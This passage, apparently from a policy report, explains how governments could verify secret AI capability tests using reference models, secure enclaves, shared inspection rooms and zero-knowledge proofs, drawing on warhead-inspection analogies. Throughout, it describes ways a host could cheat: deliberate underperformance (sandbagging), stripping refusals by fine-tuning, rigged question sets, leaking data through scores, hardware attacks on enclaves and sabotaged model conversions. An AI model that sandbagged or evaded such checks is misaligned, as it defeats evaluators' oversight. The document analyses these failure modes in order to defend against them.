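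This comparison rules out some material substitutions but not others, because different arrangements of the same material can block a single beam equally. The inspector therefore has to request measurements from several angles. The host must also be unable to change the foil between measurements of the two items, even though the inspector is not allowed to analyse it. The method still depends on the reference warhead being genuine.

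### Reference models and reference groups

An AI test can use a reference too. Suppose both governments have copies of an older model with published weights. The host gives the same secret test to this reference model and to its own new model, and the finding to confirm is that the new model scores no higher. Comparing their scores removes some sources of error, since an easy set of questions or a lenient grader will tend to raise both.

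This reference is easier to authenticate than a golden warhead. Each side can hash its copy and check that the results match, so nobody has to follow a container across the country or guard it for years.

The inspector's last-minute choice could also help catch a host that rigs the questions. A host could write two sets, claim they are equally difficult, and make its new model look weak by giving it the harder set and the reference model the easier one. If the inspector assigns the sets at random, the new model gets the easier set half the time, and a host that tried this with new questions in five rounds would escape detection only about once in 32. Random assignment doesn't prevent sandbagging, however, because a model that deliberately underperforms can do so on either set.

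The inspector can also supply a model that should fail the test, much as the Sandia panel wanted for warheads. Experts could train one to do well on a harmless stand-in task and check whether the test detects that ability. A failure would reveal nothing about the host's model, so the AI version avoids the problem the panel could not solve.

A match between two AI models shows less than a match between two warheads. Factories build warheads of one type to one design, so two warheads whose 17 radiation counts agree are probably alike in other respects too. AI developers don't build their models to a common design. Two models can get the same total score even if one is better at planning and the other at laboratory troubleshooting, and either could be much better at something the test left out. The host can therefore claim only that its model did no better than the reference on the agreed tasks,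 not that the two are alike.

A short period of extra training can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests while changing its weights only slightly, so a tolerance like the one in TRIS would be unsafe for comparing weights. If a host says it uses the same model it tested, the inspector should expect the weight files to match exactly.

A new model that does no better than a public reference model adds little, at least on the tested tasks, to what anyone can already download. That is reassuring only if the public model isn't dangerous itself. If the parties keep replacing the reference with the latest public release, the allowed capability will rise each time, so they should name one model and require a new agreement to change it.

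A group of people makes a poorer template than a reference warhead. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, only 5 of the 76 people in the internet group completed the main workflow, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 14%. If a later trial used this figure as its template, a model that doubled people's success rate could easily appear to match it. Volunteers also differ from one trial to the next, and an internet search now often returns an answer written by AI. Each new trial therefore needs its own comparison group, drawn at random from the same volunteers and tested at the same time.

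## Running a secret test on a secret model inside sealed hardware

In a supplied test, one computer has to hold the host's weights and the inspector's questions at the same time, so whoever controls that computer could copy both. Outside evaluators of commercial models already face a version of this problem, because they usually send their questions through the developer's servers, where the developer could read them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods are particularly bad at protecting the evaluators' secrets.

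The closest AI equivalent of an information barrier is a *secure enclave*, a part of a chip that encrypts what it processes so the machine's owner cannot read it. Chipmakers developed enclaves largely for cloud computing, where customers run programs on someone else's machines. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that an enclave separates three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, a chipmaker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

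### How an enclave proves what it is running

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. This key disappears when the enclave stops.

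Encryption hides the data from the machine's owner, but a remote user also needs to know what the enclave is doing with it. The chip therefore produces an *attestation*, a signed statement of which software it is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it, and the chip signs the resulting hashes.

The user then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the hashes match those of the expected software, and that the statement includes a random number the user has just sent. This number prevents the machine's owner from replaying an old attestation. The statement also contains a new public key made by the enclave, so anyone who encrypts a file with that key knows that only this enclave can open it.

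A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does, so the designers also need to publish the source code. They should make sure that everyone who compiles it gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and therefore the same hash. A single honest person who gets a different hash can then expose a substituted program. However, the processor's lowest layer of software is closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that part.

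### The procedure

An ordinary enclave protects one customer from a cloud company, but an enclave can also protect two parties from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a public program that accepts two numbers, reports whose is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both millionaires check the attestation before sending their numbers.

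A test of an AI model can follow the same pattern:

1. The host and the inspector agree on what the enclave will release and who will receive it.
2. One of them starts the enclave. The only special power this gives is the ability to switch it off.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it independently.
4. Each side can supply a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model or invented questions, so that the other can write code that works with the real one.
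5. Both sides review the code that will handle their secrets. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
6. The host sends in its encrypted model, and the inspector sends in its encrypted questions.
7. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Because the host can switch off the enclave, it could stop a test it expects to fail and blame a malfunction. The two sides therefore need to decide in advance how to interpret an unfinished test and how many restarts to allow.

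Code review is also harder than in the puzzle, because the code may be secret. A developer may not want to show how it runs its model efficiently, and an evaluator may want to hide how it grades answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The list might allow multiplying two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection.

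This helps to keep secrets in, but either side could still write its hidden code to cheat. A host could make its model perform worse using only permitted arithmetic. An inspector's grading code could encode a fragment of the model in the scores it reports, which is another reason to keep the released result as small as possible.

### Early trials

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops PySyft, software for working with other people's private data, tried the procedure in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a deliberately small test. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, which OpenAI had released publicly in 2019, in place of a secret model. The institute's secret test was five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 AI chip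 in Microsoft's cloud.

A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and the data. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code, the enclave ran it, and only the researcher received the result. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, and people spent the other 96% of the time preparing and approving the computation.

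Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic could read the institute's test code but not its data. The researcher could see the model's full architecture. Both the model and the questions were public, so nobody had much reason to attack the enclave, and the pilot is better evidence about the approval process than about secrecy. Beers and Toner thought that larger models would need significant engineering but that the basic research problems had been solved. That was optimistic, given the gaps that remained when Google tried the method on a private model two years later.

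*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge, 2025) shows how to connect a test result to the model that people later use. The enclave signs a record containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test, then publishes it in a public log. When a customer wants to use the model, a second enclave loads it and stops if its hash doesn't match the record. The customer can then confirm that the model giving the answers is the one that was tested.

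The prototype used Amazon enclaves, which had no access to AI chips. It ran a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to save memory, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on an AI chip without an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on the AI chip. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of an AI chip accounted for the rest of the increase.

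Compressing the model could also distort a safety finding. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model in the enclave got 51.4% of answers right, while the uncompressed model on the AI chip got 58.9%. If a similar loss occurred on a test of weapons-relevant knowledge, a host could pass with the compressed model and then use the more capable original. The inspector should therefore insist on testing the version the host runs.

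AI chips with their own enclaves have largely removed the slowdown from running a model inside sealed hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

On 27 August 2026, Google announced that outside organisations had tested one of its private models with questions that Google could not see. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares such a test to an exam whose questions stay hidden until the student sits down. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's small, inexpensive models. Google loaded the model's weights into an enclave in its own cloud. The enclave combined an Intel processor with a single H100 GPU.

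The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the first evaluation. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and chose only from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation of the same model, using its own private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

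AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, then decrypted, read and judged the model's answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or answers in either evaluation, and neither evaluator could see the weights. Trask and colleagues do not give the model's scores in their paper.

The evaluation therefore hid the inputs but revealed the full output, whereas a warhead barrier releases only a red or green light. Google had little reason to object, since the public can already use Gemini and read its answers. A government would be more reluctant to let a rival's staff read what a model without safeguards had written about weapons. To release only a pass or fail, the enclave would have to grade the answers itself, probably with a second AI model. Nobody could then check an odd verdict for grading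 errors. MLCommons lists automatic grading of subjective questions as one reason AILuminate results vary.

AILuminate also doesn't measure uplift, only whether a model responds acceptably to hazardous requests. MLCommons warns that a good result does not mean a model is safe. An enclave could run a set of weapons-relevant questions in the same way, but it could not replace a controlled trial.

### What Google's evaluators had to take on trust

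Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini relied on some of Google's private software, which would have taken too much work to rewrite with public components. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, and the program that checks hidden code against the agreed list could not cover all of it either. AVERI knew about both limits and accepted them.

The second gap is that an inspector cannot independently confirm that the enclave's operating system was built from its public source code. Google publishes the expected hashes, so an inspector can confirm that the enclave is running the version Google published. Outsiders have validated the build process, but it uses private signing keys, so an outsider cannot compile the code and get an identical file.

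Finally, Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report. The equivalent in a warhead inspection would be the host's laboratory confirming that the host's detector is genuine.

These gaps matter more in combination, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify the enclave. People who recommend enclaves usually assume that the cloud company and the chipmaker won't conspire against the customer. Here, Google had an interest in the result, so AVERI had to rely on Intel's and Nvidia's chips to keep Google out of its own machine. AVERI also had to trust that the code it had not read would neither copy its prompts nor alter the answers. That trust may be reasonable when a company has invited an evaluator and has a reputation to lose, but a rival government would probably refuse to extend it.

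Size is another limit. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. The H100 used for Gemini has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need at least 13 such chips, and an eavesdropper might intercept what the chips send one another. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt the links between them. The processor and the AI chips each provide an attestation, and the AI chips release their keys only after the whole set passes. But encryption may not hide everything. After the 2024 pilot, OpenMined's researchers warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about a model.

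Even so, Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing power.

### The enclave as an information barrier

Most parts of a warhead barrier have a counterpart in an enclave test:

| Warhead barrier | Enclave test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A detector measures the radiation | Test code sends questions to the model and collects its answers | The questions are secret too |
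| Metal boxes block stray signals | The chip encrypts its memory and links | The timing of messages may still leak information |
| A small computer compares the result with a threshold | Grading code compares the score with a pass mark | There is far more software to check |
| A red or green light shows the answer | The enclave releases an agreed result | AVERI received the full answers |
| A watchdog circuit erases the data if someone opens the box | The keys disappear when the enclave stops | The chip may not notice an attack on the hardware around it |
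| Test sources with known properties show that the detector works | A mock model and invented questions show that the code works | Good results with a mock model do not prove that the real one is genuine |
| The inspector dismantles a randomly chosen copy | Anyone can recompile the software and compare hashes | This checks the software but not the chip |

For authentication, the inspector relies on the attestation, the ability to recompile the software and its own review of the test code. This is better in one respect than anything available for a warhead detector, because an enclave can provide a new attestation seconds before the inspector sends its questions. Swapping the software overnight would not work, so the remaining risk is that someone might tamper with the hardware.

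Such an attestation describes the software the enclave loaded at launch. If a flaw lets someone change a program while it is running, the signed hashes may not reveal the change. Trask and colleagues suggest that an enclave would stop at once if an advanced model tampered with its test environment, because the hashes would no longer match. The enclave would stop only if the system kept measuring itself during the test.

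For certification, the host relies on the encryption, the lack of an outside connection and its right to reject the inspector's code. In a supplied test, each side needs both kinds of assurance. An enclave can serve both sides because each can check the same attestation.

As Bicakci (2026) writes in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." The paper is about AI that scores funding applications, but the same limit applies to a weapons test. Attestation can help show that a particular model file received particular questions and that a particular program calculated the score. It would be just as valid if the questions were too easy or the model had deliberately underperformed.

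### When the chipmaker belongs to one side

Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which made the chips in the 2024 and 2026 trials, are all American companies. If China wanted to test an American model in one of their enclaves, it would have to trust that the US government had not obtained the manufacturer's signing keys or ordered the manufacturer to add a hidden weakness. With the right keys, an American host could make an ordinary computer produce a valid attestation. The host could then read China's questions and report any score it liked.

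China would face the opposite risk as a host, because a weakness in the American chip might expose Chinese model weights. A Chinese chip would give the United States the same worries. When a commercial evaluator uses an enclave, the chipmaker is at least a separate company with its own reputation to protect. Between rival states, one government may have power over both the host and the chipmaker.

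A host may not need the manufacturer's help. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server attaches a device that intercepts data travelling to and from the server's memory. SC Media reports that the researchers used cheap, widely available electronics to extract secret keys, including keys used for attestation, from recent Intel and AMD enclaves. Nvidia's system relies on the processor's enclave, so the attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

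Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks, as SecurityWeek reported, and neither planned a fix. That position makes some sense in commercial cloud computing, where customers can expect a large provider to guard its buildings. It doesn't help an inspector, because the host may own the building and have sole access to the machine for months.

The two governments could keep the machine in a room they both guard, seal the equipment, and monitor it with cameras. The inspector could also choose the chips at random from ordinary commercial stock. These measures make a physical attack harder, but they cannot expose a weakness the manufacturer has built into every chip.

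Another option is to repeat the test on enclaves from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose each of three enclave types independently has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable weakness. If the inspector accepts a result only when all three agree, a false result requires all three to be weak, a 0.1% chance. But each enclave holds a full copy of the model and the questions, so a single weak one could expose them, and the chance that at least one is weak is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Using both American and Chinese enclaves in the same test would therefore help with authentication but make certification harder.

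### Building a chip for the purpose

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes new hardware that all sides could trust. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a *guarantee processor*. This processor would control everything that enters or leaves the AI chip and could sign statements about what the AI chip had done. Its design would be public, and the governments involved would monitor its manufacture.

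If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secrets, including its signing key. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by burning out fuses inside it. In principle, this would remove the main weakness that physical attacks exploit in today's enclaves. Two states could use such chips to confirm that a model stayed below an agreed score without sharing the model or its answers.

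Besides supporting tests, the guarantee processor could keep a model from running on unapproved machines or block large training runs unless several governments agreed. These powers aren't needed to confirm a single uplift finding. They might make the hardware more useful in a broad treaty, but they would also give governments more reasons to resist installing it.

Petrie and colleagues believe that some version of the idea is feasible, but expect early versions to offer less security. They also describe stopping a host from training its model to underperform on a test as a very difficult open problem. The guarantee processor might confirm that no such training took place, but it would be hard to do this without exposing how the host trains its models.

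Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that researchers should give this approach much lower priority. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing the treatment of its silicon, without adding any parts or changing the layout. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. New AI chips also take years to develop. Cankaya says that three decades of work on mutually trusted electronics for nuclear arms control have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

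### Checking each other's machines

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead proposes a system in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. The working draft, from June 2026, is mainly about monitoring a data centre's daily activity, but the method could also check a test.

The inspector installs *network taps* on the cables that connect the host's AI machines to the outside. Each tap copies the passing data and calculates hashes of it. The inspector receives only the hashes, which serve as commitments to the original data that the host keeps.

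The host also needs to know that the tap sends nothing except hashes, so it receives a copy of the tap's output through a *fibre splitter*, a simple glass part that divides a beam of light between two cables. The host recalculates the hashes from its own data and checks that they match. A rigged tap could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light, so the host passes the signal through its own equipment, which converts it to electricity and then into new pulses of light. Another splitter lets the tap check that the host has not changed the hashes.

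Only the simple optical parts and the enclosures have to satisfy both sides. They contain no processors or software, and either side can take one to a laboratory and examine it.

Later, the inspector chooses some of the hashes at random. The host must load the matching data into a small, isolated group of computers inside its own facility. The group contains at least three sets of machines, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each set reruns the model on the recorded inputs, checks that it gets the recorded outputs, and applies the agreed rule. A result leaves the room only if all the sets agree.

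Random checks can be very efficient. If a share *p* of the host's records is false, the chance that *n* checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 300 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of the records. The same chance of finding one that affects 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks, however many records there are. A single uplift test is small enough that the machines could rerun all of it.

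The reruns have to match exactly, which is difficult because AI chips round the results of their calculations, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. This occasionally changes a word in the answer. Cankaya proposes that the host record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together, so that other machines could reproduce the original arithmetic. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading models.

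The inspector's most secure computer would probably be too slow to run a large model, so it could pass the work to a fast commercial machine that the inspector doesn't trust. The secure computer would send the inputs but not the host's claimed answer, so even a sabotaged machine wouldn't have the answer it needed to fake. The part that the inspector has to trust only compares the machine's result with the host's claimed answer.

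This design removes the need for a shared chip but relies more on the room's security, because the inspector's machines must hold the host's weights to rerun the test. Cankaya accepts that almost no leakage from the room can be tolerated, and that its power supply and data connections still need secure designs. A machine rigged to leak information could also give a wrong answer on purpose, because blocking a result sends one bit outside the room. The two sides would need to limit how many such faults they allowed before investigating.

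A secret test adds a difficulty because the design sends every input to all the machines, so the host's own computers would receive the inspector's questions in a building the host owns. The room would have to prevent leaks to the host as strictly as leaks to the inspector. Afterwards, the two sides would have to wipe or destroy every machine's memory while both watched.

No one has built the complete system, and Cankaya published the draft partly to invite people to find mistakes in it. Splitters and network taps are already commercial products, but the tamper-resistant filters that would remove hidden messages from network traffic still need development. Cankaya would eventually like to replace the shared room with zero-knowledge proofs, so that no machine the inspector controls has to handle the host's data.

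## Proving an AI test result with cryptography

With a zero-knowledge proof, a host could run a test on its own computers and send the inspector only a file. The inspector would check the file mathematically, so it would not matter who made the chips or guarded the building.

For a question-based test, the host would prove that a committed model's answers to committed questions score below an agreed limit when marked against a committed answer key. The inspector would see the commitments, the limit and the proof, but not the weights, questions, answers, answer key or exact score. The best systems of 2026 can prove what a very large model answered without revealing its weights, but they do reveal the questions and answers.

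### Hashed answer keys

One way to hide an answer key, which takes little computation, is to publish a hash of each correct answer. Anyone who has the model's answers can hash them and count the matches, and the owner of the key can't change it afterwards.

Anyone can hash guesses, however. With four possible answers per question, a test of 300 questions takes at most 1,200 hashes, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second. Adding a published random number to each answer stops people from preparing a table of hashes in advance, but they still need at most four guesses per question. Even if a slow hash function took one second per guess, they could recover the whole answer key within 20 minutes.

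The owner could instead hash the answers in groups of 20, which gives 4²⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. But someone who already knows 15 of the 20 has only 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations left to try. Comparing hashes also shows only whether all 20 answers are right, not how many are. Written answers are harder to guess but also harder to mark, because "47 °C" and "47 degrees" have different hashes.

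If the random number stays secret, the hash becomes a proper commitment, and outsiders can't check guesses or mark the test until the owner opens the commitment. Any answer key that lets outsiders mark answers also lets them check guesses, so the person who knows the key has to mark the test in private and then prove that the marking was correct.

### What the host would prove

Let *M* be the weights, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ the questions and *k*₁ to *k*ₙ the correct answers. The host publishes a commitment to each of the three. If *F*(*M*, *q*) is the answer that the model gives to question *q*, the host then proves that it knows weights, questions and a key that match the commitments and satisfy

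Σ [*F*(*M*, *qᵢ*) = *kᵢ*] < *T*,

where each bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *T* is the agreed limit.

Comparing 300 letters with an answer key and counting the matches is trivial. Almost all the work goes into proving *F*, the billions of multiplications and additions that turn a question into an answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual building blocks. The host commits to the weights and the intermediate results, then uses a method called *sumcheck* to prove the sums are right.

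A tiny example shows how sumcheck works. Suppose the host has committed to the formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*xy*. It claims that the four values of *f* where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1 add up to 11. (They are 1, 1, 3 and 6.)

1. The host adds the formulas for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and sends the result, 2 + 7*x*. The inspector puts in *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, gets 2 and 9, and checks that they add up to 11.
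2. The inspector picks a random *x*, say 5, for which 2 + 7*x* is 37. The host sends the original formula with *x* = 5, which is 11 + 15*y*. Its values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 26, and they add up to 37.
3. The inspector picks a random *y*, say 4, for which 11 + 15*y* is 71. The host opens its commitment at that single point and shows that *f*(5, 4) is indeed 71.

A host that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value at a random *x*. The host then needs another false formula to support that value, and the final check against the commitment fails. The method saves no work with four values, but a sum of 2ⁿ values takes only *n* rounds, so a billion values take about 30.

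Some steps in a language model, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as sums and products. For these, the host proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

In practice, the random numbers come from hashing everything the host has sent so far. The host can therefore make the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later, unlike in the bubble-detector protocol. The formulas the host sends reveal something about the hidden numbers, so a zero-knowledge version has to mask those formulas with additional random values.

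### From 13 billion parameters to 400 billion

Proofs have become much faster since 2024. That year, zkLLM took 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues worked on reducing the computation needed for proofs of a much smaller model, GPT-2. The two big advances of 2026 are Sable, which Solberg (2026) built to run on one graphics card, and FlashProve, from Anthropic and several academic partners.

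| System | Model | Reported speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | One short input in 21.8 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |

FlashProve handles more than 40 times as many tokens a second as zkLLM did, though the comparison is rough because the chips and security settings differ. FlashProve benefits from its test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters on any one token.

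Sable is fast partly because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve hides the model's weights, although the trial used Maverick, whose weights Meta already publishes. Making a proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary use of the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI as one possible use.

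### A test of 300 questions

Suppose a test has 300 multiple-choice questions. Each fills a 1,024-token window, and the model answers with one token, the letter of its choice. The host has 300 × 1,024 = 307,200 tokens to prove. At 111 tokens a second, that takes about 46 minutes on a single H100 chip. The same chip would need less than a minute to answer the questions without a proof.

Before the first test, the host has to commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million later requests. The 300 proofs are 18.8 megabytes each, or 5.6 gigabytes in total. An inspector with one processor core can check one proof in about 21 seconds and all 300 in about an hour and three quarters. With 24 cores working in parallel, checking them all should take about five minutes. A government could run such a test in a morning on rented equipment.

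The format suits FlashProve well because each proof, by default, covers only the model's single most likely next token, and here that token is the whole answer.

Each side also needs to trust only its own software. For authentication, the inspector relies on the program that checks proofs. For certification, the host relies on the program that makes them, because a faulty one could leak the weights. Each could write its own program from the published specification. With an enclave, both sides have to trust the same chip.

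FlashProve's designers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow proof checker in Lean to compare with the fast one, and the two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec reports Anthropic's warning that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly, so people still have to compare them by hand. The program that makes the proofs has not been mathematically verified.

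The host's assurance has another gap. FlashProve reached 111 tokens a second by handling requests in batches of 24, but Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the Lean work on secrecy covers only single requests. A cautious host might insist on proving each question separately and accept a slower test until someone extends the Lean work to batches.

### Hiding the questions, answers and key

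FlashProve is designed for a customer who wants to know which model answered a prompt. The customer wrote the prompt and has read the reply, so the proof doesn't have to hide either one. An inspector who must not learn the test questions needs a different kind of proof that keeps them hidden.

In one approach, the host makes the 300 ordinary proofs but keeps them private. The inspector receives only a second, outer proof, which shows that the host has 300 valid proofs, that they concern the committed questions, and that the answers score below the limit when marked against the committed key.

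Solberg is developing a way to prove that another proof is valid, though for a different purpose, making proofs smaller. Checking one 4,096-token Sable proof takes about 4.2 million hashing steps, and Solberg can prove each step in 2.8 microseconds. That is about 12 seconds per proof, or an hour for 300, not counting the time needed to commit to the data, which Solberg has not yet measured. The outer layer therefore looks fast enough to be practical, but it still has to be finished and made zero-knowledge.

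zkLLMPoT comes closest to proving a test result among the systems that Xia and colleagues review. It shows that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. Doing this for one 512-token input took 131 seconds with a 13-billion-parameter model, excluding some of the model's operations. Because the auditor knows the inputs, the method would not hide a dangerous test from the auditor.

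Even a finished outer layer would serve only a self-test, because the prover has to know all the secrets. In a supplied test, the host knows the weights and the inspector knows the questions and the key, so neither can make the proof alone. Cryptographers have two tools for computing on secrets that are split between parties. *Homomorphic encryption* lets the host compute on encrypted questions without decrypting them. *Secure multi-party computation* splits the data into pieces that are meaningless separately, and the two sides compute on the pieces together. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds methods for verifying answers on both tools, but notes that each adds significant overhead to ordinary computation. It also notes that much of the overhead of multi-party computation comes from messages between the parties. The inspector would also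 want proof that the host used the committed weights, which would add more work.

The two sides could avoid most of this if the inspector revealed its questions to the host. The host would commit to its weights first, so it could not prepare its model for the questions. It would then return each answer with a proof, and the inspector would mark the answers against its own answer key. FlashProve can already do this. But the host learns the questions and the inspector sees every answer, so the arrangement suits harmless stand-in questions better than questions about weapons. The inspector also has to write new questions for the next test.

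A state giving a warning needs the opposite kind of secrecy from the one FlashProve offers. The weights are public, but the state wants to hide the prompt and the dangerous reply while proving that the model produced that reply. It would also have to prove that the reply is dangerous. If a second AI model made that judgement, the proof would have to cover its calculations too, and the receiving state would have to trust that model's judgement.

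### Long tasks and trials with people

Many tests of AI agents involve hours of work and far more than 1,024 tokens. The model's next step may depend on anything it has read or written so far, so a proof that covers only the latest window is not enough.

Sable can take in up to 16,384 tokens at once. It proves four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds. One sequence of 16,384 takes 398 seconds, even though the total number of tokens is the same, because the model has to compare each token with many more earlier ones. This part of the work grows with the square of the sequence's length. At that rate, a single million-token task would take more than eight days on the same chip. It would also need far more memory, since the 16,384-token proof already uses three quarters of the chip's memory.

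Tools are a harder problem than length. An agent may run programs, search the web or operate a simulated laboratory, and a proof of the model's arithmetic does not show that the tools' outputs were genuine. A host that wanted its model to fail could feed it false error messages, and the proof of the model's computation would still be valid. The two governments would have to extend the proof to cover the tools' computation, or have someone they both trust sign each tool result.

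Most of what matters in a trial with people happens outside any computer. In a trial like Hong and colleagues', a host could prove that a committed model wrote the chatbot's replies and that a committed table of results gives the reported success rates. The proof about the table would work even if the table were false. The host couldn't prove that the volunteers existed, that they made an effort or that the staff recorded their results honestly.

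### The integer version of the model

Proof systems work with exact whole numbers, but AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding differences also complicate Cankaya's reruns. The host therefore has to convert its model into an integer version with fixed rounding rules, and the proof covers only that version.

The integer version of a model sometimes ranks a different token as most likely than the original does. This happens at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another for FlashProve's model, and at 13.7% for Sable's main test model. Many of these differences must be harmless, because several words often fit equally well. In Solberg's tests of two other models, the integer versions scored at most 1.6 points lower on a general knowledge test and 1.7 points lower on school mathematics. But one integer version also changed its style, answering 527 of 1,319 mathematics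 problems step by step, compared with 92 for the original.

If the agreement caps the original model's score at 40, the parties could allow for such losses by requiring the integer version to score below 37. That works only if the host has converted the model honestly. Lim and Yong (2026) found in *Seal, Then Sample* that an early integer version of a small model produced nonsense because the conversion had limited some important intermediate values to 12 bits. Using about 24 bits solved the problem. A host could deliberately introduce a subtler error that hurts the model mainly on biology, and then truthfully prove the converted model's low score.

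The inspector could require the host to convert the model with a public program and, in principle, to prove that it had done so. The host could also deploy the integer version, so that the tested and deployed models are the same. Solberg wrote software for running the integer version, which is slightly faster than a common 8-bit format when serving one request at a time and generates text at 79% of that format's speed when serving 32. A government could still keep the original model for its own use.

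### Choosing an answer, or giving none

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Software can pick the most likely token every time, but most chatbots pick one at random according to the probabilities, which is called *sampling*. Solberg notes that FlashProve does not check the sampling and that it accepts a reply that was cut short as a valid shorter reply.

Both gaps could help a host that wants a low score. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a host that can generate ten replies and choose which to submit has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The 300-question test removes this choice by always taking the most likely token. If a test needs sampling, the inspector should supply the random numbers after the host has committed to the model. Sable can prove that a reply follows from those numbers and that the reply ended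 where the rules required.

A missing proof can also reveal information. A company that serves the ordinary version of its model can prove a reply only when the integer version agrees. Song points out that any disagreement depends on calculations hidden inside the model, so each missing proof reveals something about them. Suppose a rival suspects that the model is one of two candidates, one of which would leave 1% of replies unproven and the other none. Over 300 prompts, the first candidate would have a 95% chance of leaving at least one reply unproven. A host can avoid this leak in a formal test by using the integer version for every answer.

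In a self-test, the host knows the score before it decides whether to prove anything, so it may also refuse because it failed. Lim and Yong let each service decide what follows from a refusal. Two governments could agree that the host must prove by a fixed date whether the score is below the limit, and that giving no proof counts as a failure.

### Checking a sample of the real model's work

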